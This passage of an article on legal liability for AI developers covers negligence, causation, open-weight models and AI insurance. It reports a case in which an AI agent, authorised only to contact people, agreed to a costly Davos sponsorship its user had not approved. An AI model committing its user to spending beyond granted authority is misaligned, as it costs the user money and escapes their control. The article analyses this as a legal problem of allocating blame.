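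Ramakrishnan adds that a huge claim can make a developer more reckless. A company that expects to lose everything in court has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Weil's damages could have a milder effect of this kind. After paying $190 billion, the developer in the first example would be worth $310 billion, and its expected liability for another 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.31 billion.

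### When someone else acts in between

A plaintiff claiming negligence must show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, not just that its model was involved. If a criminal used a chatbot to attack a power grid, the victims might have to prove that more testing would have exposed the danger, that the developer would then have added a safeguard, and that the safeguard would have stopped the attack. Weil sees this burden of proof as another reason for strict liability, because nobody can trace the causal chain through a model's inner workings.

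Courts have relaxed this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of reasonable claims, as they did for asbestos workers who could not say whose fibres had made them ill. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 ruling by Judge Guido Calabresi in a drug overdose case. Under that ruling, a jury may infer that a careless act caused an accident if the act was careless because it made that kind of accident more likely. Even under strict liability, the plaintiff would have to connect the model to the attack.

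A developer may be liable even when someone else uses its model to commit a crime. In 2008 Florida's highest court held that organisations holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A developer that stored a very dangerous model carelessly could face a similar claim. The comparison is weaker for a model with many ordinary uses, since courts do not usually hold a shop liable for selling a car to someone who later drives it into a crowd.

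With AI agents, the intervening act may be one that no person chose. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised the agent to contact people but not to spend that much. He could not pay for the sponsorship, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

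Yao proposes that courts look for where an AI agent departed from what its user had authorised. If the user controlled each step, ordinary rules for tools and products would apply. If the user set a goal and the agent chose the means, a court could borrow from the rules for independent contractors. If the agent drifted away from any plan the user had accepted, the developer would bear more of the responsibility. California law already bars defendants from escaping liability merely because an AI system acted autonomously, but it does not divide the blame between user and developer.

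This approach relies on records of what the user asked and what the agent did. Yao therefore proposes that reasonable care include keeping these records and checking with the user before exceeding the agreed limits. Without a requirement to keep records, a developer might benefit from keeping ones too poor to show where things went wrong.

### Models that anyone can download

Records are scarcest when anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can log requests and suspend accounts. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model privately, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

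Suppose victims of a $1 billion cyberattack could identify the model 80% of the time if the attacker used the developer's service, but only 10% of the time if the attacker had downloaded it. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $800 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. Ramakrishnan warns that the need to prove causation can reward the riskier form of release. Negligence has the same weakness, but a jury could find the decision to publish the weights careless in itself, which gives the developer some reason to hesitate.

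That decision may also be reasonable, because open weights let independent researchers study a model and defenders adapt it to find security flaws. A developer that releases weights without a commercial motive may fall outside product liability but would still owe a duty of care under negligence law.

Damages are harder to recover across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether they have one against the American developer. An American victim of a Chinese open model could win in court but find that the developer has no assets in the United States to collect.

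### Can insurers make developers safer?

Weil's plan includes compulsory insurance, partly because some executives do not believe their models could cause a catastrophe. Damages they never expect to pay will not deter them, but an insurer that takes the risk more seriously can refuse cover or charge more. Weil suggests that a regulator could set how much insurance a developer must carry for each model, instead of deciding whether to license the model.

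Insurance can also make a company less careful. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, adjust its premium, require precautions and pay for safety research. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers, accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions, and encouraged clients to hide information.

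Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that injure people other than a company's customers. Those people cannot punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, and overconfident founders racing for market share are likely to neglect rare disasters. He proposes mandatory insurance limited to catastrophic risks, which most policies exclude, with a single specialised insurer for a few major developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers, like the one that helped to police nuclear plants. A developer could not meet the mandate through an insurer that it alone owned and used. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a larger market for AI insurance, though he states that it did not fund the research.

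The main difficulty is that insurance limits are too low. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, a thousandth of the harm in the first example. An insurer with that limit would expect to lose only $10 million from the 1 in 1,000 catastrophe, so it would have even less reason than the developer to prevent it. If the policy also covered Weil's punitive damages, the 5% chance of a near miss would raise the insurer's expected loss to about $510 million and justify much more inspection. But California, New York and some other states do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule too.

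Some insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators in 2025 for permission to offer policies that exclude AI claims. Without coverage, a rich developer has to pay claims itself, which may make it more careful, but a small company that uses AI may be unable to pay the people it harms.

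Other insurers are selling cover designed for AI. Tran reports that major insurers have been piloting policies for financial losses from chatbots' false statements. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering such cover through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. These losses are easier to price than the risks Weil wants to deter, because they are frequent and limited in size, and they fall on identifiable customers. Developers themselves have had little cover. In late 2025 OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic had just agreed to pay to settle claims over pirated books.
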